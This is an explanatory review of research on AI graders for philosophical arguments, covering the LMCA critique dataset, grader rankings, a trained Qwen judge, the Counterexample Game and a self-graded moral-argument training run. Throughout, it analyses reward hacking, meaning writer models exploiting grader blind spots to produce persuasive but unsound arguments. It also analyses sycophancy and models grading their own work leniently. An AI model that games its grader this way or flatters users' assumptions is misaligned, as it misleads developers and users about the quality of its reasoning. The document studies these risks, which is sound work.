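The project is based on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. The 2025 version of its dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contained 951 critiques of 442 positions. The positions came from books, blogs, students' coursework, competitive debates and other sources, and covered ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five other people rated some of them. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes.

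Centrality is how much weaker a position would be if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much the critique should lower the confidence of someone who had found the position compelling. For example, if centrality and strength are both 0.5, a reader who was certain should drop to 75% confidence. To reach the overall rating, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material.

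Several grading rules guard against sophistry. An appeal to authority has no strength, so pointing out that most philosophers reject a view earns no credit. A complaint that the author ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critic names the complexities. But a critic who adds nine bad arguments to one good one generally gets the same product of centrality and strength as a critic who makes only the good one. The bad arguments lower the correctness rating and can lower the overall rating, so a developer who trained a model on the product alone would not penalize padding.

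Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues generated a large number, had their best model graders rate them, and selected those the graders disagreed on. They added some that the graders had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. The dataset therefore probably has more bad critiques that seem good than a random sample. This makes it a harsh test of how a grader performs on ordinary writing, but a more relevant test for training, because training also pushes a writer model toward whatever its grader overrates.

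The dataset may be too easy in another respect, because a grader could do quite well by guessing who wrote each critique. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. The human raters could often guess the source too, although the rating procedure hid it from them.

To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing the differences. Many large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently, and discussion reduced most of them to 0.3 or less between any two raters.

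Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the view that poverty doesn't limit freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critic imagined one person born without legs and another whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, because the raters differed about how compelling the comparison was. In cases like this, it is hard to tell whether a model grader is wrong. It is easier to tell with the Aunt Dahlia critique, where the experts' ratings were within 0.05 of one another and the model's was 0.85 above the highest.

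### How close the models come

Cooper and colleagues compared models mainly by a weighted ranking error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the error is 0 if the model ranks them in the same order as the expert. If the model reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, and if it ranks them equally, the error is half that difference. The researchers average the errors over the pairs for each position and then over all positions.

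Cooper rated the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0 and the good one 1, so a model that reversed them would have an error of 1 on that pair. A model that rated the bad one 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would have no error, because the order is right. Reversing two critiques that she had rated 0.43 and 0.45 would give an error of only 0.02.

| Grader, September 2025 | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
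| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| gpt-oss-120b, compressed version | 0.131 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings have an error of only 0.173 because many pairs of critiques deserve similar ratings.

The result for gpt-oss-120b affects how much experiments in other fields can tell us about philosophy. The model was the reference grader for Liu and colleagues and the strong training grader for Mahmoud and colleagues, whose panel usually agreed with it on medicine. But its error on philosophical critiques was closer to that of random ratings than to GPT-5's. The compression may have made it somewhat worse, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a grader with a good record in medicine will grade philosophy well.

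Liu and colleagues also found that graders did better when they reasoned before scoring. On LMCA, however, the extra reasoning that companies had trained into their 2025 models made little difference. In ten comparisons of a model with and without it, reasoning lowered the error in six, raised it in three and left it the same in one, and the difference was never more than 0.015. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to LMCA.

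Human raters did better than GPT-5 on the 52 shared critiques. Their first ratings had ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024 when measured against the raters' average after discussion, while GPT-5's error was 0.068. But the sample was small, and the comparison favoured the human raters because each person's own ratings contributed to the average.

Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into a score on which 0 corresponds to random guessing. An enlarged LMCA, with 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another, makes up 20%, and DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, makes up the other 20%.

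On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The best possible score is probably about 91, because experts' ratings are noisy and even an ideal grader wouldn't reproduce them exactly. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that an ideal grader would score about 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the index is

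0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

One model already answers 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, so DTBench accounts for little of the remaining gap. The top LMCA scores were still well below 85. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

Stronger models have come out since that ranking. In September 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, included LMCA in its tests of one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, METR found that the model outperformed public models, especially on tasks with clear metrics and objective feedback, both of which are rare in philosophy.

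### Training a grader on experts' ratings

Developers can train their own grader instead of using an off-the-shelf one. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), researchers trained Qwen 3.6 to predict the experts' ratings in LMCA. The grader reads a position and a critique and responds with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then calculate the rating by averaging the possible digits, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each. If it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 40%, the rating is 6.

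They trained the model to spread its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating. This penalizes a near miss much less than a large one, which suits ratings that are themselves uncertain. If they had only trained the model's average rating to match the expert's, the model could have gotten a middling average right by splitting its probability between the two extremes.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. Training reduced the ranking error on the test set every time and closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, they also trained for longer, using only 262 critiques, and the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.053 after. It is encouraging that training needed so few critiques, because expert ratings are scarce in philosophy.

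Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers looked at the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

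Before training, the grader was far too generous to both groups. It was about three times as likely to give a worthless critique a very high rating if a model had written it. Perhaps the fluency and confidence of model prose raised its ratings. But LMCA includes, by design, model-written critiques that other graders overrated, and Qwen may make some of the same errors. So the comparison doesn't show that Qwen favours model-written arguments in general.

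To check whether the trained grader had only learned to recognise the style of bad critiques, and not their flaws, the researchers tested it on rewritten versions. Its ratings hardly changed and it still did better than the untrained grader, so it hadn't just memorised the wording of bad critiques.

Results in Mandarin were less consistent. The trained grader did worse than the untrained one on translated critiques in two of the five splits. The researchers think they may have stopped training too early. In the split they trained for longer, the error on Mandarin translations fell from 0.098 to 0.055.

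The researchers acknowledge that these tests can't rule out cues that survive rewriting. The untrained grader also gave nearly the same ratings to the rewritten critiques, so whatever had led it to overrate bad ones must have survived. Rewording can preserve a critique's confident tone or a familiar objection made in the wrong place. For example, "The first premise has an obligation built into it" is a fair paraphrase of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique and repeats its mistake.

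A tougher test would use pairs of critiques that differ only in the point that makes one of them fail. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques come close, since they make the same accusation against different premises. If the grader could reliably rank the better critique higher in many such pairs across different topics, it would be hard to attribute its success to style.

The obvious next experiment is to train a writer model to get high ratings from this grader, then have experts rate the results. The researchers had not done this when they published, and they expected reward hacking to be a major challenge. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It would test the main worry about training on graded philosophy more directly than any of the medical or programming experiments. A developer could also try one method Cooper and colleagues use to rate new critiques,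 showing a model the rubric and three rated critiques of the same position. They report that this gives fairly accurate ratings, but the method requires experts to rate several critiques of every position.

### The Counterexample Game

Many philosophical arguments depend on a counterexample, a case that a proposed definition gets wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether models could produce good ones. Their experiment follows a game that philosophy graduate students play, in which one person defines a concept, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend", and had models play both roles.

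The two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy then judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced. On average, they accepted 32% as valid. When Opus 4.5 graded the same 60, it accepted 60%. Five people judging 60 counterexamples gives 300 comparisons between a person's verdict and the model's, and the published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
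|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 |

A person agreed with 90% of Opus 4.5's rejections of counterexamples, but with only 47% of its acceptances. Mistaken acceptances are the more dangerous error in training because they reward bad work, whereas mistaken rejections mostly waste good work.

All five people and the model agreed on some easy cases. They accepted that a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing is a counterexample to defining a game as an activity done for fun. They rejected a supposed counterexample to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity, in which a rural family's nearest neighbours live two miles away. Two miles can be close in the countryside.

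A more telling disagreement was over whether children's make-believe without fixed rules is a counterexample to a later definition of a game. Four of the five people denied that it was a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify make-believe as a game. The LMCA rules would give no credit for that appeal to authority. The model may still have been right, since many people do call make-believe a game, and the raters' stricter standards may explain some of the gap between them and the model.

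The human verdicts are an uncertain guide because the raters often disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of raters. It was 0.42 between the model and the raters' majority verdict. Judged only by overall agreement, the model did about as well as another human rater, even though it accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples.

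The experiment is also limited as evidence about graders because Opus 4.5 graded counterexamples it had written itself. It may have been lenient toward its own work rather than toward bad counterexamples in general.

Drucker and Mahowald also let three other models alternate for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 accepted fell from 48% to 9%, so by the end the models were mostly repairing faults that weren't there. The experiment shows that repeated criticism can make philosophical writing longer and more qualified without making it more accurate. It involved no training, so it isn't evidence that training makes models drift toward sophistry.

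### How rare errors become common

A made-up example shows how a grader can pass a test like LMCA and still be a bad training grader. Suppose experts' ratings of most critiques average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the grader matches these ratings exactly. Suppose also that the grader always gives 1 to one kind of specious critique that deserves 0, and that only 2% of critiques are of this kind at first.

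The correlation between the grader and the experts is then 0.90, so the grader would score 90 on LMCA's measure, above the 85 that Cooper and colleagues expect from an ideal grader. Now suppose a developer trains a writer model on the grader's scores, and the specious critiques become more common while the rest stay the same.

| Share of specious critiques | Grader's average rating | Experts' average rating | Correlation |
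|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.07 |

The grader is the same in the first row and the last. It has become useless because the writer model now produces so much of the one thing it can't judge. It would still score 90 on the original test, since those critiques haven't changed either.

Training would find the specious critiques quickly, since even at 2% about 28% of sets of 16 drafts would contain at least one.

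Real graders make many kinds of error, and some would be hard for a writer model to exploit. For instance, an error that depends on an unusual feature of one position may not help with other prompts. The most dangerous errors are those a writer model can exploit on almost any topic, such as accepting a familiar objection without checking that it applies. Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia might be one of these, because a model can accuse almost any argument of assuming its conclusion.

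The trained Qwen grader gave none of the 58 worthless model-written critiques a rating of 0.9 or higher, which is a large improvement. But with only 58 critiques, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 5%. The critiques also came from models that had not been trained to fool this grader. Experts would have to keep rating new critiques from the writer model, especially those the grader rates highest, to find out whether the grader can still recognise bad arguments after training has begun.

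## What happened when a model was trained on its moral arguments?

The closest published experiment comes from ethics. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas and rewarded it for the quality of its arguments. They hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better. After training, the model gave firmer and more consistent verdicts, but its moral judgment was no better on one measure and slightly worse on two others. No experts assessed the arguments, so it is still unclear whether they became sounder.

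### Dilemmas from four novels

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, picked out 185 of them and translated each into logical statements giving a premise that describes the situation and two duties. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then confirmed that a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both.

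For example, a man may be able to feed a starving child only by stealing bread. He can save the child or obey the law, but he can't do both, so this is a real dilemma. If a neighbour had bread to spare, it would fail the check. (The sample translation in the researchers' prompt, which uses this story, would fail too. Its premise already states that the man stole the bread, which rules out the duty not to.)

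The check removed dilemmas that a model could resolve with an easy compromise, leaving 156. It did not provide correct answers for them. The solver treats both duties as absolute, so it can't represent that a child's life matters more than a loaf of bread.

Each dilemma appeared once with each of five ethical frameworks, making 780 prompts. The frameworks were Kantian ethics (centred on duty), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue ethics (character), care ethics (relationships), and social contract theory (rules people could agree to). Each prompt told the model to resolve the dilemma strictly within that framework and to make a clear recommendation.

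### The model as its own grader

During training, the writer model, Gemma-4 E4B, wrote eight answers to each prompt and graded them itself. It compared all 28 pairs of answers twice, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The grading instructions used a taxonomy of argument quality that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues had published in 2017. It has 15 qualities, counting overall quality, and *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) sets out its three main headings:

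| Heading | What it asks | Qualities under it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Do the premises support the conclusion? | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises |
| Rhetoric | Does the argument persuade its readers? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone, order |
| Dialectic | Does it help to settle the disagreement? | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to the issue, answers to counterarguments |

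The grader considered all 15 qualities and gave a verdict on each heading and on overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected training. Logic, as the taxonomy uses the term, is close to soundness, but rhetoric is persuasiveness, and the taxonomy counts it as part of what makes an argument good. Even a perfect grader would therefore give a higher overall grade to a model that became more persuasive without becoming sounder.

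Other researchers have rewarded a single quality from this family. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to edit arguments and bases part of the reward on whether a classifier rates the edited version as appropriate. That part of the reward may make an argument more civil, but it doesn't reward the model for correcting a false premise.

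De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues converted the pairwise verdicts into a strength for each answer. If two answers have strengths s and t,

probability that the first wins = e^s ÷ (e^s + ν × e^t)

where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. With ν at 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The reward also included a penalty for length:

reward = strength − 0.3 × (length − average length) ÷ standard deviation of length

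Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other seven answers to the same prompt. Training lasted 48 steps, enough to cover every prompt twice. The updates applied only to the finished answers, not to the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

### More "must", less "because"

The researchers compared the model's answers on its second pass through the prompts with those on its first. "Must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more common, depending on the framework. "Because" fell by 22% to 29% under four frameworks, but hardly at all under social contract theory. Concessions such as "though" and "even if" became less common under all five, and sentences became slightly shorter. The model wrote both sets of answers during training, so the comparison could miss changes that happened in the first few steps.

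The grader probably caused much of this. Among the eight answers to a prompt, it tended to give higher grades to those with more "must" and "should", and it favoured these words more than any other feature of style the researchers measured.

In one answer about a state execution, the later model wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". This "must" is about how to conduct the discussion. The statement sounds like progress toward a verdict but gives no reason for or against the execution.

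Other changes are harder to interpret. Words like "thus" became more common under most frameworks, but "B, thus A" offers the same support for A as "A because B". "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under four of the five frameworks, so the model had not simply turned dogmatic. It made fewer concessions, which would usually be a bad sign in philosophy, but the prompt had asked for a clear recommendation from within a single framework, so a reader could reasonably see this as better compliance.

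Answers also grew 38%, from 780 to 1,078 words, despite the length penalty. The penalty was based only on how many standard deviations an answer's length was above the average for its group of eight, so it could not discourage growth that all eight shared. The increase in "must" and "should" shrinks from 1.01 standard deviations to 0.26 after adjusting for length, so longer answers account for much of it.

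### More consistent verdicts, but no better

The researchers then tested the model on three benchmarks it had not trained on. For comparison, they gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, either chosen to show the desired behaviour or picked at random.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, chosen examples | Untrained, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
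| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Sided with both parties to a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable | not comparable |

The first row comes from 680 ambiguous dilemmas with two options each. *Position* argues that moral inconsistency is sometimes justified, but it is hard to think of a moral reason for changing one's mind when the two options swap labels. The fall in inconsistency is therefore a real improvement, but a modest one, because a model that always recommended the crueller option would score a perfect 0%. Even four random examples made the untrained model more consistent than training did.

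The next three rows come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark based on people's requests for advice. Each request also has a version told from the other party's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who got angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. A model shows moral sycophancy if it tells both the child and the mother, when each asks, that they did nothing wrong. In some quarrels both answers may be right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) adds that some untrained models give almost the same label to every post, which is not evidence of how they treat users. The rate here is near 45%, which rules out that extreme, and training barely changed the rate.

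Accepting the user's framing means answering a question without challenging a doubtful assumption in it. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a longboarder who had several bad falls, was nearly hit by a car, and asked how to become more fearless. A list of tips accepts the framing, whereas a reply that some fear is healthy challenges it. This measure is the most relevant to philosophy, where a good answer to "Since science has disproved free will, should we abolish prisons?" would first question whether science has disproved free will.

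The rise from 5.2% to 7.5% is small, and each version of the model had scored its own replies. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had Gemma-4 31B score the same replies. By its scores, the problem appeared in 54.3% of the untrained model's replies, about ten times the model's own figure, and in 58.6% of the trained model's. Because both sets of scores show an increase, the direction is more trustworthy than either pair of figures. Indirectness fell in both sets, which is probably good for people who want advice, although a direct answer to a badly framed question can do more harm than a hesitant one.

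The fables come from *MORABLES* (2025), which asks a model to pick the moral of a story. The score fell by 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8, so the particular choice of fables is unlikely to explain the fall. However, picking a fable's moral is closer to reading comprehension than to moral argument.

Two further training runs gave similar results. One used dilemmas invented by a model instead of taken from novels. It reproduced most of the change in style, so the model was not just imitating nineteenth-century fiction. The other also trained the reasoning before each answer. It recovered about two-thirds of the loss on fables, but accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often than the main run. Both runs were about as consistent as the main run and somewhat more sycophantic. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due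 to chance.

### How good was the grader?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues checked the grader on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that people had written and rated. When the untrained grader picked the same argument regardless of which came first, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, close to Gemma-4 31B's 80.4%. But the smaller grader made no stable choice on 33.5% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for Gemma.

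These ratings are weak evidence of whether an argument is sound. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers whether they would recommend that a friend use each argument in a speech. The arguments were at most 210 characters long. One of the highest-rated, in favour of banning payday loans, was that "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt". When specialists later rated a sample on ten qualities, the best and worst arguments differed most in relevance to the issue and in persuasiveness. The crowd workers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

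The evidence is better for Gemma-4 31B, which agreed with three experts on argument quality about as well as they agreed with each other. But the researchers did not use it in the training, and they report no such comparison for the small grader.

The same model wrote and graded the arguments, so training changed both the writer and the grader. On pairs where the grader had a stable preference both before and after training, its accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of pairs on which it had no stable preference rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, even though the same training made the model's moral verdicts more consistent.

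The check on human-written arguments had also suggested that the grader might be judging mostly on rhetoric, because its overall verdict matched its rhetoric verdict more often (93.7%) than its logic verdict (82.4%). On the answers the model wrote during training, however, the overall reward correlated most strongly with the grader's dialectic verdicts (0.94), followed by logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53).

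That is only partly reassuring. One of the dialectic questions in the grading prompt is whether the audience would accept the argument and its framing, which is close to asking whether it persuades. Dialectic also covers whether an argument helps to resolve the issue, and an answer full of "must" may seem to resolve more than it does. A single grader gave all the verdicts, so if it mistook firmness for good argument, it could have rewarded firmness under any heading.

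### Sophistry or a change of style?

The results show that the model's style changed, but not whether it drifted toward sophistry, because the experiment tracked neither approval nor soundness during training. The grader only compared answers from the same stage of training, so their average strength would have stayed about the same even if the answers had become far more convincing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report no head-to-head comparison of arguments from before and after training. They also acknowledge that no human evaluated the trained model's arguments.

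The training may have made the model's arguments more persuasive rather than better, since its writing moved toward what the grader liked while its judgment did not improve. But the tests measured its verdicts on other people's quarrels and on fables, and a model could get better at building a Kantian argument without getting better at either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reports that some models give moral justifications that don't match the actions they choose. If a model's arguments and choices can differ in this way, flat test scores are weak evidence that the arguments failed to improve. Blind expert ratings of arguments from before and after training, like those in LMCA, would be much more informative.

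The experiment is a poor guide to the results a leading developer would get. The model was small, its training was short, and no run used a separate, stronger grader. The researchers can't tell whether the firm style comes from self-grading or from rewarding argument quality in general.

### Other training experiments on argument

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained models on moral dilemmas with human-written rubrics in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026). The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer met, minus the weighted share of faults it contained. The best training method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 on everyday dilemmas, and from 0.45 to 0.76 on questions that called for a particular ethical theory.

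Using GPT-5 as the training grader would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of verdicts for everyday dilemmas but only 69% for questions about ethical theories. Scores rose just as much on the theory questions as on the dilemmas despite the lower agreement, which is a little worrying. The researchers report no human assessment of the trained model's answers. The rubrics are also open to dispute, because *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that rubrics written by models follow the benchmark's guidelines more closely than the human-written ones do.

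The answers were very similar. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger had to decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six answers from three differently trained models all described the situation, listed pros and cons for two options, and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private word to the brand. Zhang and colleagues call this "apparent multi-perspective consideration without substantive diversity". They suggest that good moral answers resemble one another more than good solutions in mathematics do. The rubric may instead have rewarded a template that mentions every stakeholder. The paper includes no answers from the untrained models to this dilemma, so the template may predate the training.

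In *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025), a model earned 3 points for choosing the action that Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled as right under a given framework, plus 0.3 for each of the framework's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points for keywords. This is much cruder than rewarding argument quality, because the right choice and seven keywords would earn full marks whatever the argument. Training for utilitarianism raised the model's alignment score from 0.207 to 0.964 on 50 new dilemmas, so the model did learn to choose the actions labelled as utilitarian. Training for virtue ethics produced no improvement. Neither result shows whether the reasoning supported the choice.

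When claims have known answers, a developer can do better than An and Du, who had only a framework's label to use in place of a correct answer. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) rewards a model for producing arguments for and against a claim that lead a separate system to the correct verdict.

The clearest sign that approval and good reasoning don't always go together comes from an older experiment on public debates. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) paired ordinary arguments with fallacious ones written by ChatGPT, then trained models to prefer the ordinary ones. They tested the trained models on 100 topics from a different source. GPT-4 both chose the better argument and checked for fallacies.

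| Training method (Llama-2) | Preferred to the starting model | Fallacious arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 58% |
| Direct training on the pairs (DPO) | 59% | 61% |
| Training that also names the fallacy (FIPO) | 62% | 45% |

GPT-4 preferred the DPO-trained model's arguments on most topics, but they were no less likely to contain a fallacy. The share with a fallacy rose by 3 points, which is too little to mean much with 100 topics. Appeals to emotion increased from 7% to 16%. If freedom from fallacies can stand in for soundness, this fits the definition of a drift toward sophistry, and it happened even though the preferred argument in every training pair was the better reasoned one.

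FIPO also trained the model to recognise which fallacy each bad argument contained, and the resulting model did better on both measures. It is doubtful how far this carries over to philosophy. The training arguments were only 5 to 20 words long, too short to state an objection and answer it, and their fallacies were mostly textbook ones such as generalising from too few cases. A philosophical argument can avoid these fallacies and still fail because of one false premise.

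## Is philosophy more exposed than other subjects?

Graders make mistakes in every subject, but in most subjects some of those mistakes eventually come to light without a grader, as when a faulty program crashes or a misdiagnosed patient fails to improve. Several writers on AI argue that philosophy has no such correction, so training could go on rewarding bad arguments without anyone noticing. Their case is strong for disputes about basic premises but weaker for philosophy as a whole, because people can often judge an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Hard legal questions have much the same problem.

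### Incompatible views that all seem plausible

Wei Dai, who has written for years about how AI might handle philosophy, argues that training a model directly for plausibility gives little assurance that it will reach the truth. People who begin philosophically confused can end up in analytic philosophy, continental philosophy or one of several non-Western traditions, and they find their own tradition's conclusions highly plausible. Many of those conclusions are incompatible with each other, and which ones a person reaches depends on the path they took.

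The premise is hard to deny. If three equally popular schools give incompatible answers to a question, at least two-thirds of their members are wrong, however plausible they find their answer. The premise may exaggerate the conflict a little, since rival traditions often ask different questions.

The inference needs more care, because plausibility can be a poor guide to truth and still be better than nothing. In the sixteen-draft model, a grader heavily biased toward polish still improved the average argument unless the more polished drafts strongly tended to be less sound. But Dai's argument gives a reason to doubt that more graders would help. Averaging over many essays removes mistakes that graders make independently, but not mistakes shared by a whole philosophical school. If 60% of graders accept a premise and 40% reject it, essays that rely on it will tend to score higher, and training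 will push the writer model toward the premise whether or not it is true.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and ethics, argues that having professional philosophers judge a model's arguments would train it to write what sounds persuasive to philosophers, which may not be correct. In *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, he suggests that philosophy in particular has this problem because it is roughly what remains after people have moved every problem they know how to study formally into a separate field, as they did with physics and, more recently, neuroscience. On this account, philosophy lacks a reliable check because a question that acquired one would stop counting as philosophy.

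That definition is too simple, since philosophers still teach and publish logic, which has very reliable methods. Dickens's objection to expert grading applies to any subject that experts grade. Economists who score a model's policy proposals reward what sounds right to them, and a bad proposal can sound right. But governments try economic policies, and the results provide some evidence, even if it is slow and hard to interpret. So philosophy is more exposed to the objection only if it gets less feedback than other fields.

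### Feedback from easier cases

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy is more exposed than other subjects. He compares it with other work that experiments and formal methods can't easily check, such as long-range forecasting or arguing that a new AI system is safe to release. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In forecasting and AI safety, researchers can use easier cases to learn which methods tend to work. Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 today, but researchers can score the same forecaster on questions about next month, or on old forecasts whose dates have passed. Releasing a very powerful model to test an argument that it is harmless would be unsafe, so researchers can test arguments of the same kind on systems that could do little damage.

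Carlsmith thinks philosophy, and ethics especially, never gets empirical feedback of this sort. Historians can record how moral opinion has changed and where people have come to agree, but their records don't show whether the agreement is correct.

Philosophy's easier cases include questions of logic and authorship, and also views that once had serious defenders but that philosophers have since given up. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives the example of logical positivism, which held that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or can be tested by experience. A developer could check whether a grader finds the flaws in the old arguments for it. Such cases are limited in number, though. The blogger also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability on which philosophers still disagree, and invites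 readers who reject that example to choose another.

Easier cases help only if success on them carries over to harder ones. The evidence so far is discouraging, since the extra reasoning trained into 2025 models did little to improve their ratings of philosophical critiques. Success may still carry over if, as Carlsmith suggests, much of philosophy simply extends clear thinking, logical consistency and habits that have worked in other fields, such as preferring simpler theories. Those habits would probably help a grader notice a muddled essay on free will, but they might not help it decide whether unpredictability is enough to make a choice free.

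### Judging the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on a reply to this kind of pessimism. They accept that nobody has an answer key for questions such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but they claim that people can still evaluate arguments about them, particularly when they know what the other side has already said.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that people's judgments about the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. Or he could object that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of good at stake are infinite.

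A reader can say a lot about both objections without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. Both are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. The trolley objection is more central, but it will always rely on intuition. Bob can more easily make the objection about infinity hard to dispute, but it would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had limited her proposal to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophers on both sides of a debate often agree about which arguments matter, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments, even though few of the big debates have ended.

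Their own ratings provide some support. After discussion, raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. They also agreed that another critique was middling. It responded to the position that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets voters be honest without thinking strategically. The critic described a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and hates a third. If the third has no chance, this voter should approve only her favourite, so she does have to think strategically. Four raters gave this critique overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35.

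The method works less well when an argument comes down to a clash of values. Another position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 and remained far apart after discussion. The raters disagreed about how far the position already accounted for this objection, since anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's freedom.

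Sometimes judging an argument requires judging its conclusion. If a position rests entirely on the existence of God and the critic simply denies that God exists, a rater can't say how strong the critique is without taking a side. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people often find imagined cases compelling or not depending on the conclusions they already accept. So their reply works best against Dickens, since experts can recognise bad reasoning for a view they share. It doesn't fully answer Dai's point about rival schools, which may reason equally well from different starting points.

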